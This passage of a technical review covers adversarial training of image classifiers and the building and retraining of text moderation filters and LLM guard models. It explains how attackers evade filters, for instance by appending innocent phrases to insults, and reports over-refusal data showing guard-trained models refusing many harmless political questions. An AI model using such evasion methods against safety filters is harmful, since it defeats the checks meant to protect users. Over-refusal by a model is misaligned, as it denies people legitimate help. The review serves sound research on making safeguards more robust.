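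Because $d_\theta$ is hard to adjust directly, an attack finds roughly the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each correctly classified image, and the classifier trains on the changed image. Ding and colleagues proved that taking a suitable step to lower the loss at the exact smallest change moves the boundary away from the image. But classifiers trained only this way had such a flat loss around each image that PGD had trouble finding the smallest change, so Ding and colleagues added an ordinary loss on the unaltered images.

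MMA training did reach images that the standard method had left behind. In one experiment that measured changes by straight-line distance, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 training images. After standard training with a limit of 2.5, 37.8% of them were still within 0.05 of the boundary. After MMA training the share was 20.4%. Accuracy on the test images, with the change limited per pixel as usual, was:

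| Training method | Unaltered | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

At the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to the image, MMA training gained less than a point over the standard method. It helped more against larger changes and was easier to set up. Standard training with $\varepsilon$ = 24/255 did no better than guessing, whereas MMA training still worked with $d_{\max}$ set well above any distance the classifier could achieve.

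### Boundary thickness

A classifier's scores can change abruptly at the boundary or gradually across a wide region. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed measuring the width of that region. They take a training image $x_r$ and an attacked version $x_s$ that the classifier puts in another class, draw a straight line between them, and measure how much of the line falls in a chosen range of scores:

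$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\Big].$$

Here $x(t)$ moves along the line as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the probability of the first class minus that of the second. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 where $g$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and 0 elsewhere.

For a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability in the usual logistic way, the thickness is a fixed number divided by the length of the weight vector. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, the values that Yang and colleagues used in their first experiments, that number is about 1.95. For the earlier filter with a weight vector of length 5, the thickness is 0.39. Doubling the weights and the threshold reduces this to 0.19. A score band rewards that doubling, while thickness penalises it. (With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set at the edges of an SVM's own band,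 thickness equals the full width of that band, $2/\|w\|$.)

Thickness has the opposite weakness, though. Halving the weights and the threshold doubles it but makes the filter no harder to evade.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared training without a penalty on large weights, training with one, and "mixup", which trains on blends of two images and of their labels. Boundary thickness and accuracy on images spoiled by noise, blur or simulated weather both increased in that order. During adversarial training, five common ways of limiting overfitting all thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Each of these methods also changes the classifier in other ways, so the association is weak evidence that thickness itself caused these improvements.

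### Weighting images by how few steps flip them

Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, made the most direct attempt to concentrate adversarial training near the boundary. They observed that even large networks couldn't fit all the altered training images, and argued that a network should use its limited capacity on the images that are easiest to attack. As training goes on, more images become hard to attack, and these may outweigh the rest, which would explain why robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training. In their runs of the standard method, it fell from 52.0% at its best point to 46.7% at the end.

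Their method, GAIRAT, counts the number of PGD steps $\kappa$ that an image survives before the classifier gets it wrong, up to a maximum of $K$. The altered image's loss then gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

rescaled so that the average weight is 1. A very large $\lambda$ makes all the weights equal, as in standard adversarial training. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the values in the main experiment, the weights before rescaling are:

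| Steps survived ($\kappa$) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ($\omega$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that the classifier still labels correctly after all ten attack steps gets almost no weight, while one it mislabels before any attack has $\kappa = 0$ and gets the full weight. The step count is not very informative while the boundary is still forming, so all images had equal weights for the first 60 of the 120 passes through the data.

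At the end of training, GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy was 53.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 46.7% for the standard method. Under a stronger version of the attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, the figures were 50.3% and 46.1%. GAIRAT was about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images. These are medians of five runs, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs.

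The paper's appendix already contained a reason for caution. On a smaller network, a different kind of attack reduced robust accuracy to around 40% with or without the weights. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between that attack and the PGD attack used in training, and left the issue for later work.

### What remained under other attacks

By then, Croce and Hein (2020) had published a standard way to check such claims, called AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that search in different ways, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. AutoAttack runs a new search against each classifier, which makes it a much harder test than a fixed attack set, but it doesn't adapt its methods to a particular defence as a determined attacker would.

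They ran it on 49 published classifiers whose answers involve no randomness. Robust accuracy came out lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. For three of the methods above, the figures on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
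| MMA | 47.2% | 41.4% |

TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. MMA training went from level with the standard method to 2.6 points behind it, at least at this limit on the size of the change. Ding and colleagues had tested every image with 320 attacks, but all were versions of PGD.

The results of the individual attacks suggest what went wrong. Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD that differ in the loss they try to raise. The MMA classifier's accuracy was 50.1% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.7% under the attack with a different loss. The standard classifier's accuracy was 44.8% and 44.3%. The attack with the usual loss therefore missed weak points in the MMA classifier that the other attack found, which is consistent with the flat loss that Ding and colleagues had noticed during training.

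Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found the same kind of problem in GAIRAT. They kept the PGD attack but rescaled the network's outputs during the search, which changes the loss that the attack follows without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Robust accuracy was:

| Training method | 20-step PGD | Stronger PGD | 20-step, rescaled | Stronger, rescaled |
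|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

Rescaling made the attack less effective against the standard classifier and much more effective against GAIRAT. An attacker would use whichever version works better, so the lowest figure in each row is the relevant one. On that basis, GAIRAT's lead of 4.2 points under the stronger attack became a deficit of 2.8. The comparison is imperfect because the unscaled figures come from the GAIRAT paper, while Hitaj and colleagues ran the rescaled attack on a different standard classifier that was already public. However, AutoAttack had left a public standard classifier with 44.0%, still above GAIRAT's 43.3%, so none of the reported gain seems to have survived.

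Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking. PGD follows the slope of the loss, and if the slope is nearly flat or points the wrong way, the search stalls even when a misclassified image is close by. They argue that the unequal weights weaken the slopes by biasing the network towards some images. Giving PGD more steps barely helped, as expected if the search had stalled. The results are strong evidence that ordinary PGD had overestimated GAIRAT's robustness. The evidence that the weights were the cause is less direct, because Hitaj and colleagues didn't vary them.

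GAIRAT's developers reported one AutoAttack result, for a variant trained with 500,000 extra images. It scored 59.64%, against 59.53% for the same method without the weights, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. This wasn't a clean test of boundary weighting, because the variant trained against two kinds of attack and the weights only shifted each image's emphasis from one to the other. Images far from the decision boundary therefore still contributed to training.

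AutoAttack soon became a routine check. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that had used it on more than 120 defences. Researchers also kept proposing other ways to weight images, as in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023).

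Of the three training methods, only TRADES kept its gain. It applies its second loss term to every image, with no cutoff or explicit weights. MMA training and GAIRAT, which single out images near the boundary, both fell behind the standard method. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, but these results do not support the idea that extra emphasis near the boundary makes a classifier more robust.

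### From pixels to words

The lesson that carries over most easily to text filters is about testing. The GAIRAT experiments used PGD to produce the training images, set their weights, pick the best stage of training and measure the final robustness. A classifier that had become harder for PGD to attack, but no more robust to other attacks, would have done well at every step. A text experiment can go wrong in the same way if the same program rewrites messages for training and writes the test messages. Later tests of guard models have the same problem.

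Distance from the boundary can also be measured for text by attacking the example, with the number of edits a sender needs as the counterpart of GAIRAT's step count. This count can rank messages differently from their scores. A message that scores 0.4 above the threshold but has no effective disguise is safer than one that scores 1.2 above it but would get through with a single well-chosen word. Choosing retraining examples by score takes less computation, but it will sometimes choose the wrong ones.

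The limit on the size of a change is much harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. A sender can also rewrite the whole message, which no small value of $\varepsilon$ would cover.

A small edit to a text also doesn't always preserve the label. Image researchers assume that changing each pixel by 3% leaves a cat looking like a cat, though Ding and colleagues cite work showing that people can sometimes see changes within the usual limits, and note that some unedited images are more ambiguous than others. In text, "how do I kill this process" and "how do I kill this professor" differ by one word but need opposite decisions. A filter trained to give the same answer to every message within one word of the original has to get one of them wrong. The same conflict appears in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where more robustness can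 only mean less accuracy. Someone therefore has to check the meaning of the edits used to train a text filter, because limiting the number of changed words isn't enough.

Wrong or disputed labels make GAIRAT's weights even riskier. Its developers considered discarding misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but chose to give every misclassified image a large weight. That may be reasonable for photographs of cats and ships, but in a moderation dataset, where many apparent errors are wrong or disputed labels, it would give those labels the most influence.

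MMA training and GAIRAT also both trained on images that an attack had altered, and used distance to the boundary only to decide which of those images counted or how much, whereas boundary-focused retraining uses items as ordinary users wrote them. With unaltered items, the usual loss already favours those near the boundary. Under logistic loss, an example's effect on the classifier's raw score is proportional to the gap between its probability and its label. The harmless Linux question from the first section, at 0.47, therefore has about 16 times the effect of the library question, at 0.03. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this built-in emphasis, and argue that explicit weights are necessary only because adversarial training weakens it. If they are right, a text filter trained on unaltered messages needs extra weight near the threshold less than the image classifiers did.

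## Matched harmful and harmless examples, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, researchers began deliberately writing matched pairs of examples, which differ little in wording or topic but need opposite decisions. For instance, a filter has to treat "how do I kill this process" and "how do I kill this professor" differently, but the items that happen to score near its threshold may include nothing like either. The writer of a matched pair starts from the policy and tries to write one item it prohibits and one it allows, regardless of how the current classifier scores them.

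A policy might ban hate speech but let people report it. "Go home, you X", where X is a slur, breaks the rule. "He shouted 'go home, you X' at me" doesn't, because the writer is describing abuse. Suppose a linear filter blocks any post that scores above zero, and it scores the insult 0.3 and the report 0.2, so it wrongly blocks the report. Each training step raises or lowers the weight of every word in the post by 0.1.

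| Training | Insult | Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| On the report alone | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| On both posts | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Training on the report alone lowers the weights of all eight of its words, including the four that make up the insult, so the filter now lets the insult through. When the filter trains on both posts, the weights of the shared words rise by 0.1 and fall by 0.1, so only the weights of "he", "shouted", "at" and "me" change, and the filter classifies both posts correctly. Boundary-focused retraining would do the same if both posts appeared in the traffic and scored inside the band, but a matched pair supplies both posts without those conditions.

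The pair creates a new weakness. The filter ignores word order, so anyone can now add "he shouted at me" to an insult to try to evade it, much as spammers added innocent words. A language model uses word order and can in principle tell a quotation from an attack, but it may still learn to associate certain phrases with harmless text.

### Revisions compared with more ordinary data

The idea comes from work on film reviews. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to turn negative reviews into positive ones and positive ones into negative ones, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers picked the reviews at random, without using classifier scores.

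Classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appeared under both labels and stopped predicting either.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same number of reviews without any revisions. That is the kind of control missing from the spam studies. The accuracy of an SVM and of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, was:

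| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Doubling the number of original training reviews barely improved the SVM's accuracy on revised ones. Replacing half of them with revised reviews improved it greatly, but lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points, or about seven of the 488 reviews in the test set. The stronger model gained much less because it already relied less on words like "horror".

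Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the workers' style, since the same pool of workers wrote the revisions for training and testing. BERT could tell an original review from a revision 77% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test, and Kaushik and colleagues tried five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The mixed training set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons and raised BERT's accuracy by about four or five points on each source. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of examples matters, not only their number, though nobody in these tests was trying to evade the classifier.

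Human revisions are expensive. Workers took about five minutes to revise each review and earned $0.65, more than 40 times the price of a spam rating in *Going Mini*. Language models can also write revisions. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and they had a language model write counterparts that differed more from the originals. Training on these improved sentiment classifiers and, in some settings, worked better than training on human revisions.

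### The policy's boundary and the model's

Matched examples can also test a classifier. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that whoever builds a dataset should also write small variations on its test items, most of which change the correct label. For a test item $x$ and some measure of distance $d$, a contrast set is a sample from

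$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the *correct* label of $x'$. The boundary in question is the true one, and the classifier's own scores play no part. In practice, Gardner and colleagues left $d$ to the judgment of experts, which avoids the problem of measuring small changes to text but makes the result depend on the experts.

A classifier is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right. This is much stricter than accuracy. If a test set pairs insults with reports that contain the same word, a filter that blocks every post containing that word gets half the posts right but none of the pairs. A filter that gets 90% of the insults and 90% of the reports right may get only 80% of the pairs right.

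Gardner and colleagues advise against watching a model's answers while writing the variations, because this biases the set toward that model's failures. They call adversarial examples almost the opposite of contrast sets, since an attacker wants to change the model's decision while the correct label stays the same. A contrast set stays valid until the policy changes, whereas the examples near a classifier's threshold change every time the classifier is updated.

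"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) presents contrast sets, which are test items changed slightly, usually so that the correct label changes, for ten datasets, none of them about moderation. Models performed up to 25% worse on these sets than on the original test items. One person could often write 1,000 items in about a week. A contrast set can prove that a classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, but it can't show that the boundary is right beyond the few points tested.

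### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, combined label-changing edits with deliberate attacks. Twenty trained annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier trained on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. The researchers then trained a new classifier with the new posts added, and the annotators tried to fool that one. Over four rounds they collected 41,255 entries.

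From the second round on, annotators created half the entries by editing the other half, without feedback from the classifier. They changed the target of an attack from a minority to "the local council", negated the attack, or quoted it and commented on it. They were told to change as little as possible, provided that the result was realistic and "firmly" met the criteria for its new label.

Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular kinds of hateful and harmless content, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. Annotators also found each new classifier harder to fool, which is more informative than a result on a fixed attack set. But the rates at which they fooled the classifiers aren't strictly comparable, because their instructions also changed. After the second round, for example, Vidgen and colleagues banned template sentences in which only the name of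 the group varied, and from the third round they sent annotators to real hate sites for inspiration.

It is impossible to say how much of the 35-point rise came from the matched edits, because each round also added new posts written to fool the classifier, and the mixture of training data changed drastically. For the third classifier, Vidgen and colleagues repeated the second round's data 100 times. Since 80% of each round went into training, about 8,000 entries became some 800,000, well over half of the classifier's training data. They did show that tens of thousands of carefully written posts can correct a classifier that was 60% accurate after training on nearly half a million ordinary ones.

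Annotators also disagreed more about the labels for harder examples, as with messages near a spam filter's threshold. For the original entries, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, when more of the hate was implicit.

### A harmless counterpart for every rule

Kaushik's workers edited whatever reviews they received, but a guard model has to cover hundreds of rules. Its developers can generate matched pairs from the rules themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small guard models that Astroware AI built this way and released in July 2026. The models have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and screen only prompts.

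The developers wrote 46 policy areas with 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the requests most easily confused with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the requests include analysing a fire investigator's report. A language model then writes a harmless counterpart on the same topic, using the same vocabulary where possible, from one of nine legitimate angles such as law, history, journalism or forensics. The build fails if a counterpart is missing. Of the 1.26 million training and test prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular rule, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

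The developers guard against some obvious shortcuts the classifier could learn. They apply the same disguises, such as role-play or a block of code, to both examples in a pair, so that a disguise doesn't indicate whether an example is harmful. They also keep both examples and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9%, against 87.0% for the best other open guard model in the comparison. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two sets of figures for the larger model, 4.7% blocked and 7.7% missed in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduced wrongly blocked prompts or missed ones.

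These results don't show how much the counterparts contributed, because the developers report no version trained without them. The model also started from a recent base model and was trained on a large generated corpus and a separate supply of ordinary harmless prompts, any of which could have raised its scores. Its biggest leads, of seven to eight points, were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the developers had patterned their own prompts on the training portions of both collections.

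Their multilingual test is a more direct warning that pairing may not be enough. They translated harmful prompts together with their harmless counterparts, so every language had both. The smaller model's errors were:

| Language group | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
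| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

(The accompanying text compares the other groups with 4.3% for English, the benchmark figure, instead of 22.1%.) The developers blame the small share of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian training data, 28.7% and 30.1%. That doesn't fit their numbers, because the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the model blocked about a third as many harmless prompts. Poorer translations or the base model being weaker in Indic and Southeast Asian languages seem more likely to me, but the developers tested neither explanation.

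### The price on the harmful side

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what harmless counterparts do. It trained the open model Qwen3-8B, rather than a separate classifier, to refuse requests for political propaganda and still answer factual questions about politics. A refusal isn't a score compared with a threshold, so the results apply to guard models only by analogy.

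Refusal training alone made the model refuse far too many harmless prompts. In one version, refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

López-Ávila and colleagues then generated pairs around a shared topic. One harmless half asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. Its harmful half tells the model to argue that the enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. They added about 5,000 harmless halves to training data that already contained some 32,000 harmful political prompts, and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs:

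| Result on 1,539 pairs | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 507 (32.94%) | 64 (4.16%) |
| Harmful prompts refused | 1,414 (91.88%) | 1,350 (87.72%) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. The improvement on harmless prompts is far larger than chance variation, since changing the random seed in other runs moved the refusal rate on those prompts by at most 6.5 points. The loss of about four points on harmful prompts is less certain, because the seed moved that rate by up to three points. But a later comparison on two models also found losses, of 2.9 and 4.4 points, so the effect is probably real.

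That later comparison also helps show whether any harmless examples would have worked. Before the harmless halves were added, the training data already included 5,000 general harmless prompts, yet Qwen3-8B still refused 53.0% of the harmless prompts in the test pairs. Adding 5,000 harmless halves cut this to 4.6%, while refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The harmless halves therefore seem to have fixed the model's behaviour only around the political line they described. Adding another 5,000 general prompts instead would have been a cleaner control, but it seems very unlikely that they would have cut refusals by 48 points.

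Whether the trade is a good one depends on how common harmful requests are and on how much worse it is to answer one than to refuse a harmless question. If near-line traffic contains $h$ harmless prompts for every harmful one, adding the harmless halves reduces the total cost as long as a miss costs less than

$$\frac{443}{64}\,h \approx 6.9\,h$$

times as much as a wrongful refusal. With equal numbers, a miss can be up to about seven times as bad. With nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, it can be 62 times as bad. For propaganda requests, that probably favours the harmless halves. For instructions on making a chemical weapon it might not, and a developer could reasonably leave more harmless questions unanswered.

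### Who pays for each error

Over-blocking and missed harm affect different people. Someone whose question about refugee policy goes unanswered knows it at once and can complain. The people who later read the propaganda have never dealt with the model, so they can't report that it failed to refuse. A developer who relies on complaints to tune the system will therefore tend to hear more about over-blocking than about missed harm, at least for requests of this kind.

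With hate speech, both errors can fall on the same people. A missed insult reaches the person it targets, and blocking that person's report of it silences them. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers flagged counter-speech and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. Average error rates don't show who is affected. The smaller HaloGuard model blocked 23.9% of harmless prompts on average across its multilingual test, but that average is a poor guide to how often it blocked harmless prompts in Hindi or Tamil.

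### Whose line the pairs describe

Each pair reflects where its writer thinks the boundary falls, and writers differ. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. They had crossed the boundary in different ways, so any single pair covers a small part of it. Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier performed substantially worse on posts by annotators whose work it hadn't trained on. After that, they drew about half of each test set from such annotators.

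The pairs for political refusals lack that safeguard because the same generator wrote both the training and test pairs, though from different source prompts. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction. A model that learned only to answer questions and refuse instructions would get both right. One of the harmless halves also asks about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. These are only two of 1,539 pairs, but a person from another team would probably notice mistakes like these.

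Not everyone would agree that the examples labeled harmful are harmful. Arguing that a border agency deserves condemnation, for instance, is ordinary political speech in a newspaper column. López-Ávila and colleagues accept this and call where to draw the line between harmful and harmless a "normative deployment choice". HaloGuard's developers treat a similar disagreement as error. They reviewed 1,420 of their models' benchmark failures against their own policy and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were wrong labels in the benchmarks, including one on a request for a joke about men. On that basis, the smaller model's rate of missed harm falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of those labels do look wrong. But the developers reviewed only failures, so they could not find prompts that both the model and the benchmark had wrongly labeled harmless. They also judged the labels by the same policy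 that had shaped the training data.

HaloGuard is designed to detect requests for harmful help, so "Go home, you X" is outside its scope, and its developers say it gives stand-alone abuse a score near zero. It would presumably allow both the insult and the report, which is correct under its own policy, but allowing the insult is wrong under the hate-speech policy.

Even a perfect matched pair doesn't show how to label the cases between its harmful and harmless examples. Annotators whose examples must firmly meet the criteria of each label will write an insult and a report of one, and skip policy-borderline cases such as "proud X here" or "he called me an X and he had a point". A classifier trained for the widest margin would put its boundary halfway between the two examples, for geometric reasons unrelated to the policy. Settling the borderline cases requires a clearer rule, or labels from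 several people who read each item itself.

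## Retraining guard models on ambiguous examples, since 2023

Some developers of guard models have returned to the approach used for spam filters, retraining on examples that are hard for the current model to classify rather than on matched pairs based on a written policy. Since 2025 they have mostly done this with models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which requires a different way to find examples near the threshold. Most of the gains they report are below one point of F1, and none of their studies compares retraining on the chosen examples with retraining on the same number of random ones.

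### Finding the boundary of a model that reasons

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for guard models. Meta trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters on 13,000 private examples to read a prompt or a response and write a verdict. WildGuard (2024), a model of the same size, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Its developers also released their training data, which several later guard models use. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 over 13 test sets of 60.4% for Llama Guard and 82.0% for WildGuard.

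These models write the verdict immediately, so the probability of the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. A guard that reasons first is harder to score, because the reasoning it writes usually determines the verdict that follows. For the question about killing a Linux process, the guard might write in one run that the user wants to stop a program, and then give "harmless" a probability of 0.99. In another run, it might write that the request mentions killing, and then give "harmful" a probability of 0.99. Both scores are far from the threshold, even though the verdict depends on which reasoning the guard happens to write.

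The probability that matters is an average over all the reasoning $r$ the model might write about an item $x$:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{harmful}\mid x, r).$$

The developer estimates the sum over $r$ by sampling, because there are too many possible values to add up. They run the guard $k$ times on the same item, with some randomness in its word choice, and count the verdicts. If the verdicts are mixed, the developer treats the item as close to the boundary.

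This works differently from a band of scores. If the guard gives the correct verdict with probability $q$, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect verdict is $1 - q^k - (1-q)^k$. For four samples:

| Chance of a correct verdict ($q$) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selecting the item | 88% | 75% | 34% | 4% |

A band excludes every item outside its limits, but this rule occasionally selects items on which the guard is almost always right. Easy items are so common that the rule still selects many of them. With 100,000 items at $q = 0.99$ and 5,000 at $q = 0.70$, it selects about 3,900 of the easy items and 3,800 of the harder ones.

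The rule also skips items that the guard gets wrong every time, which a thick threshold would include. Skipping them removes some of the label noise discussed earlier, because a confident "error" is often a wrong label, but it also removes correctly labeled items that the guard consistently misjudges.

### GuardReasoner

Liu, Gao and colleagues started with 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write the reasoning, which averaged about 3.6 steps. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce this reasoning and the verdict.

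The next stage focused on the decision boundary. The team ran each trained model on the training items several times and kept the items with mixed verdicts. To find more, they trained three further models on different parts of the data and added the items on which those models gave mixed verdicts. The two steps produced 23,000 training pairs for the smallest model, 14,000 for the middle one and 15,000 for the largest, equal to 11% to 18% of the number of training examples.

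Each pair consists of one correct answer $y^+$ and one incorrect answer $y^-$ to the same item, both with their reasoning. The model trains on them by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference:

$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

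Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly the frozen copy restrains the new model, is 0.01. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how many of the $k$ answers were wrong:

$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}},\, 0.2),$$

where Norm rescales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the guard calls the Linux question harmless three times and harmful once, the difference between incorrect and correct answers is −2, the lowest that four mixed answers can give. If Norm is a simple linear rescaling, the question gets a weight of 0.8, while a threat that the guard classified correctly only once in four attempts gets 1.2. Training pairs one of the three correct answers with the incorrect one. At first the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $0.8 \times 0.693 = 0.55$. If training raises the log-probability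 of the correct answer by 5 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 15, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls only to 0.48, although the relative odds of the two texts have changed by a factor of nearly 500 million. This loss never reaches zero, whereas an SVM's loss is zero outside its band, so only the selection of items concentrates this stage on the boundary.

The average F1 scores before and after this stage were:

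| Model size | Average before | Average after | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.01 | 81.98 | 78.57 | 77.18 |
| 3 billion | 81.94 | 82.61 | 80.00 | 80.80 |
| 8 billion | 83.34 | 84.04 | 80.35 | 81.09 |

The average rose for all three model sizes. It also rose for all three, though by less, when the team used only the pairs from the model's own answers, so pure chance is a less likely explanation. But the smallest model got worse at recognising harmful prompts, its main task. Its average rose because it got 3.0 points better at detecting refusals, and most of that gain came from a single set of 499 responses.

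Liu, Gao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but they list the finished 1-billion-parameter model twice, with averages of 81.98 and 81.75, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They also kept some ordinary training on written-out reasoning in this stage to stop the model from deteriorating, and did not test the effect of the example weights separately. Part of the gain may therefore come from further training, regardless of which examples were used.

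### Correcting only the model's errors

After testing GuardReasoner, the team sampled predictions that disagreed with the test labels and asked three annotators to relabel those items. With the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92.

This procedure almost inevitably favours the model, as does the HaloGuard developers' review of their own models' failures, because it misses the errors that the model shares with the original labels. The label has only two values, so correcting the label on an apparent error always turns that error into a success. GuardReasoner's annotators also saw the model's verdict and explanation while relabelling, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

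Llama Guard 3, whose errors nobody had reviewed, gained only 0.9 points on the same prompts when scored against the corrected labels, so GuardReasoner's lead over it grew from 12.6 points to 20.6. A fair check would have annotators who hadn't seen any model's answer relabel a random sample of items.

Even so, many of the original labels may well be wrong. If the training labels have similar errors, GuardReasoner's weights are a problem, because when the guard usually classifies a mislabelled item correctly, its answers are counted as errors and the item receives a weight close to 1.2.

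### Repeating doubtful items

In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien tried a simpler use of mixed verdicts in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuard's data, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then had a trained guard answer each training item four times. It answered 85% of the items correctly all four times. They treated items with two or three correct answers as difficult, added extra copies of them to the training set, and trained the model for a second round. They left items with one or no correct answers out of this group to separate difficult items from mislabeled ones.

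Overall F1 rose from 0.841 to 0.848. It improved more on responses (0.836 to 0.846) than on prompts (0.846 to 0.849). The average on two tests with custom policies fell from 0.878 to 0.875.

The gain of 0.007 is hard to distinguish from chance. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained models on four different random subsets of 5,000 examples, overall F1 had a standard deviation of 0.005, so two such models would typically differ by about as much as the reported gain. Models trained on all the data probably vary less. But another change, training on half of the examples without reasoning, raised the score to 0.846 or 0.847 with no selection of difficult items.

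Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained with the same number of random items repeated. The second round gave the model more training of every kind, so the result doesn't show that repeating difficult items caused the improvement.

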